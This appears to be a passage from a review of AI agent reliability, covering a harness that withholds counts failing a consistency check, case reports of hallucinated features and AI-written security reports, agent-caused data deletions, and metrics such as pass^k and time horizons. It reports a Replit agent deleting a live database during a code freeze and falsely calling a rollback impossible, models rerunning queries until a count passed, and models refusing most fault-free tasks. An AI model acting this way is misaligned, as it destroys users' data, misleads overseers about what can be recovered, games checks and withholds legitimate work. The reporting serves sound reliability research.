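The researchers found two other silent faults. Three APIs ignored a filter if its value contained a typing error, and 6 of the 14 they could test returned fewer records per page than requested without reporting an error. Altogether, 11 of the 15 APIs had at least one of the three faults. Fifteen research databases are too few, and too similar, to show how common these faults are in web APIs generally. But together with Li and colleagues' results for commercial services, the findings suggest that silent failures are not limited to a few careless companies.

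### Checking whether the counts add up

A single response often contains no sign of these faults, so Dip and colleagues built a harness, SilentGuard, that sends extra queries. It uses invariants, which are properties that any correct service must satisfy. The main one concerns counts. For any two conditions A and B:

```
records with A and B + records with A but not B = records with A
```

Suppose a catalogue contains 400 records, including 120 tumour samples, of which 90 passed quality control. A user asks how many tumour samples passed. The right answer is 90, but a service might ignore the quality filter, or it might match only the start of each word and wrongly include 15 samples marked "tumor-adjacent", 10 of which passed.

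| Query | Correct service | Ignores the quality filter | Matches only the start of the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour and passed | 90 | 120 | 100 |
| Tumour but not passed | 30 | 120 | 35 |
| Tumour | 120 | 120 | 135 |
| Does it add up? | Yes: 90 + 30 = 120 | No: 120 + 120 ≠ 120 | Yes: 100 + 35 = 135 |

The check catches the ignored filter but not the faulty word match, because the service with the faulty match gives wrong answers that agree with one another. A check that uses only the service's own responses cannot detect a perfectly consistent error.

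The harness has to repeat the check for each condition. If it removed the tumour condition instead in the same example, the service that ignores the quality filter would report 120 records that passed and are tumours, 280 that passed and are not, and 400 that passed in total. These numbers add up, so the check would miss the fault.

The identity also assumes that every record either meets a condition or does not. If some samples have no quality result, a correct service may leave them out of both groups, and the check will raise a false alarm. Live totals can also change between queries, which can cause false alarms too. The identity held for all 25 real queries that the researchers tried, which is encouraging, but the sample is small.

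When a count fails its check, SilentGuard repeats the check once. If the count fails again, the harness removes it from the response and suggests that the model try a different query or answer that the count cannot be determined. The harness rejects any answer based on an unchecked count, and after two rejections it gives the "cannot be determined" answer itself.

### Evidence, permission and enforcement

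To test the harness, Dip and colleagues made a simulated catalogue of 400 records and 36 counting tasks. They inserted six kinds of silent fault, such as a dropped filter or a total capped at five. The faults persisted, so asking again did not help. The averages for seven open models were:

| What the harness did with a suspect count | Wrong answers with a fault | Range across models | Correct answers without a fault |
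|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 32–87% | 84.9% |
| Warned the model | 70.1% | 19–87% | 86.3% |
| Warned it and said it could abstain | 18.2% | 0–59% | 83.5% |
| Withheld the count | 1.7% | 0–4% | 84.9% |

The small effect of the warning is surprising, because the models showed signs of noticing it. In an earlier version of the test, their average stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43 after a warning. In 40% of the wrong answers, they mentioned the warning but still gave the number.

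Dip and colleagues explain these results by separating three things a safeguard can provide. Evidence is a test result showing that the response must be wrong. Permission means telling the model that "cannot be determined" is an acceptable answer. Enforcement means the harness, not the model, controls what happens to a failed result.

In one experiment, a second model judged the answers, either with or without extra counts as evidence. Without the extra counts, 71.7% of answers were wrong when the judge only gave advice, and 70.8% were wrong when the harness blocked the answers it rejected. Blocking barely helped because the judge had no way to recognise a wrong count. With the extra counts, 71.2% were still wrong when the judge only gave advice, but only 6.1% were wrong when the harness blocked rejected answers.

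Allowing the models to abstain helped just as little when they had no evidence of an error. When a prompt told them to be cautious and allowed them to abstain, but the harness ran no check, they gave wrong answers in 73.3% of runs. Permission to abstain helped only when the model had a specific reason to doubt the count, and even then it helped some models much more than others. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that training rewards guessing, though the experiment does not show where the models' habit of guessing came from.

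The harness also has to hide any count that fails the check. In a variant that accepted only counts that passed but left the failed ones visible, 8.8% of the answers were wrong. About half of these wrong answers came from models that kept changing the query until a different count passed, then reported that count as the answer to the original question.

### Results for three stronger models

The same test on three versions of GPT-5.6 gave a similar overall result. Withholding the count cut their wrong answers from an average of 70.2% to 0.5%. But they reacted very differently to milder measures:

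| Model | No guard | Warning | Warning and permission to abstain | Count withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% | 1.4% |

Sol did worst of the three models without a guard but best after a warning, so a model's record without evidence is a poor guide to how it will use evidence. When the researchers told the models to run the count check themselves, wrong answers fell to 4.5%. But accuracy on fault-free tasks fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because the models refused to answer most of them. With SilentGuard, accuracy on fault-free tasks was 98.1%.

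These figures are harder to verify than the main results. The three researchers ran the tests on an internal platform at Genentech, the biotechnology company where they all work, and company policy prevents them from releasing the logs. Others can rerun the published code and tasks but can't recount the original answers. The team also added these tests after the planned experiments and didn't record predictions beforehand, as it had for the planned ones. All three models tested come from one company.

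### The price of withholding an answer

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mainly by leading models to give no answer. In 95.8% of runs with a fault, the open models answered that the count could not be determined, and their share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Most of the lost correct answers probably came from one fault in which the service mishandled only queries containing "not". Under that fault, the original count was right, but the check failed because the service mishandled the check's own queries.

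The size of this drawback depends on how often services fail. If a quarter of the runs had a fault, an unguarded agent would answer 90% of the tasks, and 24.6% of its answers would be wrong. With SilentGuard, it would answer 67%, and 3.3% of those answers would be wrong. The harness also roughly doubled the time per faulty run, from 9.2 to 18.9 seconds, and nearly tripled the number of tokens.

The 1.7% error rate applies to faults that the researchers had in mind when they designed the check. They later wrote six new kinds of fault and ran the harness on them without a model. Wrong answers fell from 61.1% to 24.5%, a much smaller improvement. The remaining wrong answers all came from faults that kept the counts consistent, such as a search that also matched other forms of a word.

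Having the harness calculate the count by another route, instead of giving up, produced correct answers in 57.3% of runs with the original faults. With the new faults, however, the harness released 102 wrong counts in 216 runs. It had "repaired" 49 of these and marked them as verified, which would give a user more reason to trust them than an ordinary wrong answer.

The count identity also doesn't help with requests that create something. Dip and colleagues found that 61 of 84 operations in 13 public APIs allowed some exact check, but none of the 61 changed any data. For the calendar task, a harness could read the new calendar back. The researchers list this kind of check but did not test it. It would reveal that the service had silently ignored `time_zone`, but only after the wrong calendar had been created.

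## Reported cases and developer surveys

Outside experiments, nobody has planned a check, and the company that makes a piece of software may be the first to discover a false claim about it. *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* (Holovaty, 2025) describes such a case at Soundslice, a website for playing and practising music.

### A format that Soundslice did not accept

Soundslice has a scanner that converts photographs of sheet music into notation that users can edit and listen to. Holovaty regularly reads its error logs to see which images give poor results. In 2025 he began to find screenshots of ChatGPT conversations containing ASCII tablature, a plain-text way of writing guitar music that the scanner did not support. He was puzzled for weeks, until he tried ChatGPT himself and got instructions to enter the tablature at Soundslice to hear it played.

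Soundslice had never offered this feature. The mistake resembles an invented field name, because it attributes a nonexistent input to a real service. People who followed the advice had no obvious reason to doubt it, and Holovaty worried that the failure made his company look bad. He does not say how many people were affected, and the logs would not include anyone who created an account, looked for the feature and left without uploading anything.

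The company considered putting disclaimers on the site, but decided to write an importer for ASCII tablature instead. This had been near the bottom of the list of software Holovaty had expected to write that year. He was glad to help users but unsure whether a company should develop features in response to misinformation.

ChatGPT's claim was false at first but is now true. The provider of a web API could do something similar by accepting `time_zone` as a second spelling of `timeZone`. That would prevent the error on one service, but the provider would have to support both names from then on, and models could still get names wrong on other services.

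### Security reports about code that does not exist

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, have received false claims about their software since at least 2023. From 2019 the project paid people who reported genuine security flaws. *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, a January 2024 blog post by curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, describes two early reports that seemed to come from language models.

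In the first report, the sender claimed that details of a serious flaw had leaked the day before their official publication. But the changes he had found concerned older flaws. He said he had used Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, which let Stenberg dismiss the report quickly.

The second report, in December 2023, claimed that curl's code for WebSocket connections could write past the end of a block of memory. It was in good English and proposed a fix. Stenberg read the code three times in 19 minutes without finding the fault. He then questioned the sender and closed the report that afternoon. He suspected that a model had written the replies but could not be sure.

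In May 2025, evilginx (2025) submitted a more elaborate report, *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit*, which claimed that a malicious server could crash curl and might be able to run code on the user's machine. The report included a program for the server and the expected output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a program as it runs. The output showed curl crashing inside a function called `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame`.

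The project closed the report as not applicable. heise online's *cURL maintainer*, which appears to cover the same report, says that the function does not exist in curl and that an AI apparently hallucinated it. If so, the crash inside that function must be invented too. The report had other signs that nobody had checked it. A patch in it identifies two versions of a file as `1a2b3c4` and `d4e5f6a`, which look like placeholders, and the "Prepared by" line is blank.

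The sender could have searched for the function name in a few seconds. According to Stenberg, each report instead occupied three or four members of the security team for half an hour to three hours each. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report. In *[Daniel's week] May 9, 2025* (2025), he counted six reports that were "AI slop", his term for worthless AI-written submissions, and 32 security reports in all so far that year.

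The share of reports that the project confirmed as security flaws fell sharply in 2025, then recovered:

| Period | Share of reports confirmed as security flaws |
|---|---|
| 2019 to January 2024 | 15% (64 of 415) |
| 2025 | Under 5% |
| March and April 2026 | About 15–16% |

Stenberg ended the payments on January 31, 2026. He blamed AI in part, but he also complained of people who exaggerated minor findings, and he suspected that the money attracted careless reports.

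In 2025, heise online quoted Stenberg as saying that curl had not received a single valid security report written with AI assistance. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), he wrote that almost every report now involved AI to some degree, that most were of very high quality, and that slop was no longer a problem. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Senders rarely name their tools, so he infers the use of AI from the wording and from very detailed duplicates.

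Better models and tools probably explain much of this change. The project had also ended the payments and moved its reporting system to GitHub and back to the security platform HackerOne. People may also have begun to check a model's claims before sending them. The confirmation rate covers only submitted reports, so it can rise even if the models' raw output is no more accurate. But the end of payments would not by itself explain why the number of reports went up.

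The newer findings still tend to be less important than claimed. In one batch of 45 AI findings from 2026, the curl team classed 5 as security flaws, 36 as ordinary bugs and 3 as not bugs. The remaining one was completely wrong, and its proposed fix would have introduced the flaw it was meant to fix.

### Commands that destroyed files and databases

An agent that runs commands can do damage before anyone reads what it reports. In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager experimenting with code, asked Google's coding agent Gemini CLI to move some files into a new folder. According to the AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if the folder existed.

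Gupta's analysis, as the AI Incident Database relates it, is that the Windows command `move` renames a file when the destination does not exist. With simplified names, the sequence would have been:

| Command | What the agent expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| `mkdir project` | A new folder called `project` | No folder |
| `move notes.txt project` | `notes.txt` in the folder | `notes.txt` renamed `project` |
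| `move app.py project` | `app.py` in the folder | `app.py` renamed `project`, replacing the notes |

By the end, only the last file remained. Every command was real and had valid arguments, so a check on command names would have found nothing wrong. The mistake was to move files into a new folder that did not exist, which listing the folder's contents first would have revealed. Gupta discovered the loss when he could not find the folder. The agent then tried to recover the files from that same nonexistent folder.

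ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident* notes that his original post on GitHub is no longer available. The exact sequence of events is therefore harder to verify than Holovaty's story, which Holovaty published himself.

A few days before Gupta's loss, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for people in the business software industry. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, was building an app by "vibe coding", which means describing the software to a model and letting it write most of the code. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted the database during a code freeze, when it had instructions to change nothing without human approval.

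The agent then told Lemkin that he could not get the data back. In a July 19 post quoted by the AI Incident Database, Lemkin wrote that Replit had called a rollback "impossible in this case" but that "the rollback did work". He could have learned this from Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes as saying that a rollback returns an app to an earlier checkpoint and also reverses any database changes.

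This second mistake could have done more lasting harm than the deletion, because Lemkin might have given up on data he could still restore if he had believed the agent. He told Fortune that he would have challenged the claim if he had known what he later learned. Fortune credits Lemkin with recovering the data, while an article quoted in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. Both accounts agree that the data was recovered, so the main harm seems to have been lost time and trust.

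Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from those used by live apps. It was also working on a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. The freeze had depended on the agent following an instruction. Separate databases would protect live data even if the agent ignored an instruction, as long as it could not access the live database. Dip and colleagues found the same distinction between warning a model about a suspect count and withholding the count.

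A similar accident in 2026 began when a user named Grigorev set up a new laptop incorrectly, Fortune (2026) reports. As a result, his automation could not tell his real system from duplicates that were safe to delete, and the agent erased the real system. Grigorev recovered his data with help from support staff at AWS, Amazon's cloud service. He wrote afterwards that he had relied too much on the agent, and that letting it both prepare and carry out the changes had removed the checks that should have stopped the deletion.

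Nothing in this account suggests that the agent invented a command. The agent had wrong information about Grigorev's system, so even a model with perfect knowledge of Amazon's interface could have made the same mistake. Someone who knew which system was real might have caught the mistake by reading the list of planned deletions first.

### Apologies as evidence

After the July 2025 accidents, both agents wrote dramatic apologies that the press quoted widely. Gemini CLI wrote, "I have failed you completely and catastrophically," according to a report quoted on Slashdot. Replit's agent wrote that it had broken explicit instructions and had panicked when its queries returned nothing.

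These statements are weak evidence about the cause. A model writes an explanation the same way it writes any other answer, and a user who has just lost data is likely to ask for one in a way that invites a confession. The Replit agent said it had destroyed "months of work", although by SaaStr's account the vibe coding had lasted nine days. It was also wrong about the rollback, so there is no particular reason to trust its description of its own panic.

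The record of commands is more useful than the agents' remarks. In the Gemini case, it could show whether the agent checked for the folder before moving the files. In the Replit case, it could show whether empty results came just before the deletion. This matters because agents in *SilentProbe* drew false conclusions from empty results, and the Replit agent's remark about panic does not establish that empty results led to the deletion.

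### From single cases to rates

These cases show some of the ways such failures spread. ChatGPT sent many people to Soundslice with the same false belief. People submitted model-written reports to curl without checking them, which left the checking to volunteers. Gemini CLI's mistake spread within a single task because each command relied on the one before.

Like other case reports, these give no failure rate, and they are skewed towards striking failures. People rarely write about an agent that moved files to the right folder, but an apology from a machine makes a good headline. The accidents described here were also all noticeable in the end, because a folder was missing, a database was empty or an error log was filling up with odd pictures. A request that used the wrong time zone without raising an error would probably never be reported in a newspaper.

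curl is a partial exception, because its maintainers count all the reports they receive, good and bad. But even their figures describe one project. In January 2026 Stenberg published a comparison from HackerOne in which curl's volume of reports had risen sharply over the previous year, while the volumes at Ruby, Node and Rails, three other open-source projects that pay for reports, had stayed flat or fallen slightly. Anyone who generalised from curl in 2025 would have overestimated the problem elsewhere.

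Asking developers gives a wider view, but the answers depend on who is asked and how the question is worded. In April 2026 Stenberg asked on the social network Mastodon whether other open-source projects had, like curl, begun receiving more reports of higher quality. *High-Quality Chaos* lists 27 other projects where people said yes, including Firefox, Git, the Linux kernel and Ruby.

He calls the poll quick and unscientific. He asked his followers to confirm a trend he had already described, and the result was a list of those who agreed, with no count of those who did not. The replies are good evidence that other projects besides curl had seen the change by then, since maintainers know what they receive, but they can't show what share of projects saw it.

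A survey with a random sample and neutral wording would fix those problems but still miss the failures nobody noticed. To count those, researchers would have to sample AI-written code in use, including code nobody has complained about, and check its requests against what each service actually does.

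## Repeated runs and what unsupervised use requires

If a task takes 50 requests and every one has to be right, an agent that gets 99% of its requests right completes the task only about 61% of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.61). Average accuracy per request doesn't show how often the agent completes whole tasks. Average accuracy per task does, but it doesn't show whether an agent that succeeded today would succeed on the same task tomorrow.

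### How errors compound

If each step has the same chance p of being right, the chance that n steps are all right is p to the power of n:

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

To complete 99% of its 50-step tasks, an agent could make only about one error in 5,000 steps.

This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that a single error ruins the task, but real agents often recover from errors. Suppose 60% of an agent's errors produce an error message, and the agent fixes all of those. The share of steps that stay wrong falls from 1% to 0.4%, and the success rate over 50 steps rises from 61% to 82%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, attributes progress on long tasks mainly to greater reliability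 and better adaptation to mistakes.

An early mistake can also make later steps worse. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) scores each call twice, once with a correct history in the model's context and once with the model's own earlier calls. The difference between the scores measures how much earlier mistakes harm later calls.

The share of calls that run without an error is a poor substitute for either score. In *ResearchGym* (2026), which gives agents real AI research problems, 83% to 87% of an agent's actions ran without an error, depending on the problem. But the agent completed only 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average and beat the supplied baseline on the main sub-task in just 1 of 15 full runs.

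### Succeeding every time

Researchers use pass^k to measure whether success is repeatable. *CORE-Bench* (2024) defines it as the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. If an agent has an 80% chance of success on a task and its attempts are independent, its pass^3 is 0.8³, or 51%, while its pass@3 is 1 − 0.2³, or 99%. A benchmark averages these figures over all its tasks.

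Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly on pass^k. An agent with a 90% chance of solving each task succeeds 20 times in a row on only 12% of them. One that always solves nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth has a pass^20 of 90%. The second agent would be much easier to use without supervision, because a developer could find the tasks it fails and avoid giving it those tasks.

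In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. A program checked the final records and failed any run with a wrong, missing or extra change.

| Model | Average success on one run | Success on all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
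| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 succeeded on all 20 runs for 47.5% of the tasks. If every task were equally hard and the runs were independent, that figure would be about 0.03%. It is higher because the model solves some tasks every time and others rarely or never. Kimi-K3 is 9 points behind in average success rate but 30 points behind in the share of tasks solved on all 20 runs, so a company that compared only the averages would miss most of the difference. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once, which matters only if something can identify the successful attempts.

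Many of the failures were also hard to see. In about 80% of each model's failed runs, on average, the agent did not recover from a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search, and it sometimes carried on as if the action had worked. In another 10%, the agent changed the records but left them in the wrong state.

Repeating a task does not help if the agent fails it the same way each time. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each analytical task. In one group of tasks, failures recurred across attempts, and 11 of 13 agents did not get all three attempts right on any task. The best agent did so on 11% of the tasks.

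An agent may also be more consistent in which tools it uses than in the values it gives them. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) ran six models ten times each on 19 tasks and scored their consistency from 0 to 1. The models scored 0.87 for their choice and order of tools and 0.69 for the values they put in the calls. According to *Skill Roulette* (2026), consistent tool use was associated with correct results, but consistency in the values had no significant link to correctness. That is plausible, because differently worded calendar titles can all be acceptable, and a model can repeat the same wrong time zone in every run.

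### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where an average success rate is not enough to certify a system. They divide reliability into four dimensions:

| Dimension | Question | Main measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing each time? | Variation in results, actions and cost over five runs |
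| Robustness | Does it cope with small changes? | Accuracy after the change divided by normal accuracy, up to a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it will fail? | 1 minus the Brier score |
| Safety | How bad are its violations of the rules? | 1 minus the violation rate times average severity |

The score for consistency of results on each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if the split is four to one, and 0.04 if it is three to two. The other measures of consistency cover how much the types of action an agent takes, their order, and its use of resources vary between runs.

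To test robustness, the researchers made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed data formats and names in the tools, and had GPT-4o reword each instruction in five ways. To measure safety, another model checked for violations and gave each a severity weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that broke a rule in 10% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, would score 0.95. The overall reliability score averages the first three dimensions in the table and leaves out safety because an average could hide a rare disaster.

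The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The latest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used two benchmarks: GAIA, which has 165 tasks that require web browsing and work with files, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the main analysis used the remaining 26.

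Over these two years of releases, overall reliability improved much less than accuracy. It rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Results still varied between runs even though the researchers, where possible, set the models to choose the most probable token. Small differences in rounding and server load can change the steps an agent takes.

Progress was uneven across the dimensions. Recent models' stated confidence was more realistic and they broke fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds were still their most common violation. Most models still performed well when tools failed or formats changed, but many did worse when the instructions were merely reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

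Rabanser and colleagues address the objection that reliability will come automatically as models improve. They agree that a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, but point out that current models are far from perfect accuracy. They also list several limits of their study, including its use of only two benchmarks and one harness for each.

Their consistency score can also fall when an agent becomes more useful. If an agent goes from succeeding in none of five runs to succeeding in three, its score on that task falls from 1 to 0.04. Some of the gap between accuracy and reliability may therefore come from tasks that models used to fail every time and now sometimes solve. Pass^k does not have this problem, because a higher chance of success never lowers it.

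The newer results from Li, Ko and colleagues suggest faster progress for at least one family of models. Claude Opus 5 completed 47.5% of the tasks on all 20 runs, while Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 32.1% on a single run. A model's all-20 rate can't exceed its average, so Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.6's all-20 rate by at least 15 points. Among OpenAI's models, however, GPT-6 Astra averaged 58.3%, less than the older GPT-5.4's 65.4%.

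### The cost of a stricter standard

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports reliability in terms of task length. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon uses the stricter standard, so it is shorter. METR finds both from the same fitted curve, which has this form:

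```
chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)
```

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR put the 50% horizon of GPT-5, a 2025 model, at about 2 hours 17 minutes. With an illustrative value of 0.8 for b, the same curve gives:

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 24 minutes |
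| 95% | 3.5 minutes |
| 99% | 26 seconds |

The last two rows extend the curve beyond what METR has measured. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. But it found similar trends for the 50% and 80% horizons and expects horizons at higher success rates to follow the same pattern. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes a doubling time of four months to METR's original chart. If horizons grow at that rate, the 80% horizon in this example would reach 2 hours 17 minutes about ten months after the 50% horizon did.

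A model with a 50% success rate may succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user could depend on it for the first group, but would need to know in advance which tasks those were.

These figures also have wide margins of error. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that very few penalize mistakes. A model can usually start again after a failed attempt at a task, but not after emptying a customer's calendar. METR's November 2026 update added longer and more open-ended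 tasks. Models did worse on those that required judgment, and when models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff considered none of them useful.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks agents did inside the company that would take a person 4 to 8 hours. The success rate for these tasks therefore partly reflects human help, although an intervention need not have corrected an error. An automated classifier judged the outcomes and excluded those it was unsure about. Success rates had generally risen since January, but Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that from June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

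### A thousand calls a day

Suppose a company's agent makes 1,000 API calls a day, 1% of them are wrong, and 60% of the wrong ones raise an error. Each day, six wrong calls will raise an error and four will fail silently. The harness can usually retry after an error, but it first has to check that a booking or payment did not go through despite the error.

To catch the silent errors, the company could have a person check every call before it takes effect. At two minutes per call and a dollar a minute, this costs $2,000 a day and occupies more than four full-time employees. Assume that the reviewer catches 70% of the silent errors, or 2.8 a day. Whether this is worth the money depends on what each error costs:

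| Type of call | Loss per silent error | Daily loss without review | Loss that review prevents | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read, such as counting meetings | $5 | $20 | $14 | $2,000 |
| Reversible write, such as creating a calendar | $50 | $200 | $140 | $2,000 |
| Irreversible write, such as a payment to a stranger | $5,000 | $20,000 | $14,000 | $2,000 |

The dollar amounts are invented, but the method works with any figures. Review pays for itself when a silent error costs more than $2,000 ÷ 2.8, or about $714. A silent error in a read can also cost more than that, for example if someone uses a wrong count to decide on a medical treatment.

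Most agents make both reversible and irreversible calls. If only 50 of the 1,000 calls are irreversible, checking those takes 100 minutes and costs $100 a day. At the same error rates, those 50 would produce one silent error every five days, an expected loss of $1,000 a day, and review would prevent $700 of that. The company can run the other 950 without review.

Expected loss doesn't show whether errors are spread out or happen together. An average of four silent errors a day may mean four unrelated mistakes each day, or 400 identical ones every hundredth day after a provider renames a field. A company that could easily absorb four wrong payments a day could be bankrupted by 400 in one afternoon. A limit on the number or value of payments per hour protects against this better than a lower average error rate.

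### How much people check

The 70% catch rate is also an assumption, and it may fall as the number of items to review rises. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a software company that set out to double its output with AI. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026.

By the end, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The work per reviewer doubled, and the form of review changed:

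| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | About 19% | About 84% |

About half of all pull requests received a human approval without comment, both before and after. A silent approval can follow careful reading, but the typical reviewer gave about twice as many of them a month as before, while reviews with comments stayed at about three a month.

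The company did not see an obvious fall in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after merging AI-written code. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but not against slower damage, because these measures miss defects that nobody has found. They also studied only one company, which was unusually enthusiastic about AI.

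Among changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones were about as likely to get a human review as human-written ones, received about 9% more comments, and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. The shortage of reviewers affected the whole system, so a company can't fix it just by marking which changes came from a model.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar mixture in public AI projects belonging to 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed this gap. The review rate fell below 30% for contributors the paper calls fleet operators. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so the agents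 explain at most part of why it is low.

The survey and interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) do not support the idea that AI review solves the difficulties AI creates by increasing the number of changes. AI review also creates more checking, since 89% of respondents said they check whether AI comments on the changes they review are valid.

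None of these studies measures what share of errors reviewers catch. The defects that Patel and colleagues collected had all passed human review, which shows that people miss some but not how many. In the worked example, if a heavier workload halved the catch rate to 35%, review would pay for itself only if a silent error cost more than about $1,430. A company that required approval for every call could end up paying reviewers who approve payments without checking them, while believing that the payments had been checked.

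### When an agent can work alone

Rabanser and colleagues argue that how reliable an agent needs to be should depend on how independently it works. An agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks may be a good assistant if a person approves its output, but unacceptable working alone if it fails unpredictably on the rest. That rule is sensible for payments and deletions but may be too strict for other work, where a 10% failure rate can be acceptable without supervision if each failure is minor, visible and reversible.

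An agent might look for free meeting times overnight and put draft invitations in a test calendar. If a call fails, the harness tries again or leaves a note. If a draft has the wrong time, someone can delete it in a few seconds. Supervising the agent would take more time than fixing its mistakes and would remove most of the benefit of using it. Much coding work is similar when an agent works on a separate copy of a project, tests run automatically, and nothing reaches users until someone merges the changes.

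Each condition depends on the others. A wrong time zone, for example, is reversible only if somebody notices it before the meeting has passed. It is therefore worth making silent errors visible, for example by reading a new record back after creating it or withholding a count that fails a check. In the worked example, an automatic check that caught three of the four daily silent errors would do slightly better than the human reviewer and might cost only a fraction of a cent per call.

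The means of undoing an agent's actions also has to be something the agent can't change, such as a backup it has no permission to delete. SaaStr and Grigorev avoided permanent losses only because their data was still recoverable.

People can still check a sample of the results afterwards. If four of 1,000 calls contain silent errors, a random sample of 50 has only about a 19% chance of including one. If a renamed field has spoiled 400 of the calls, the same sample will almost certainly include several. Sampling can therefore reveal a repeated mistake with little checking, but it isn't enough when a single call must not go wrong.
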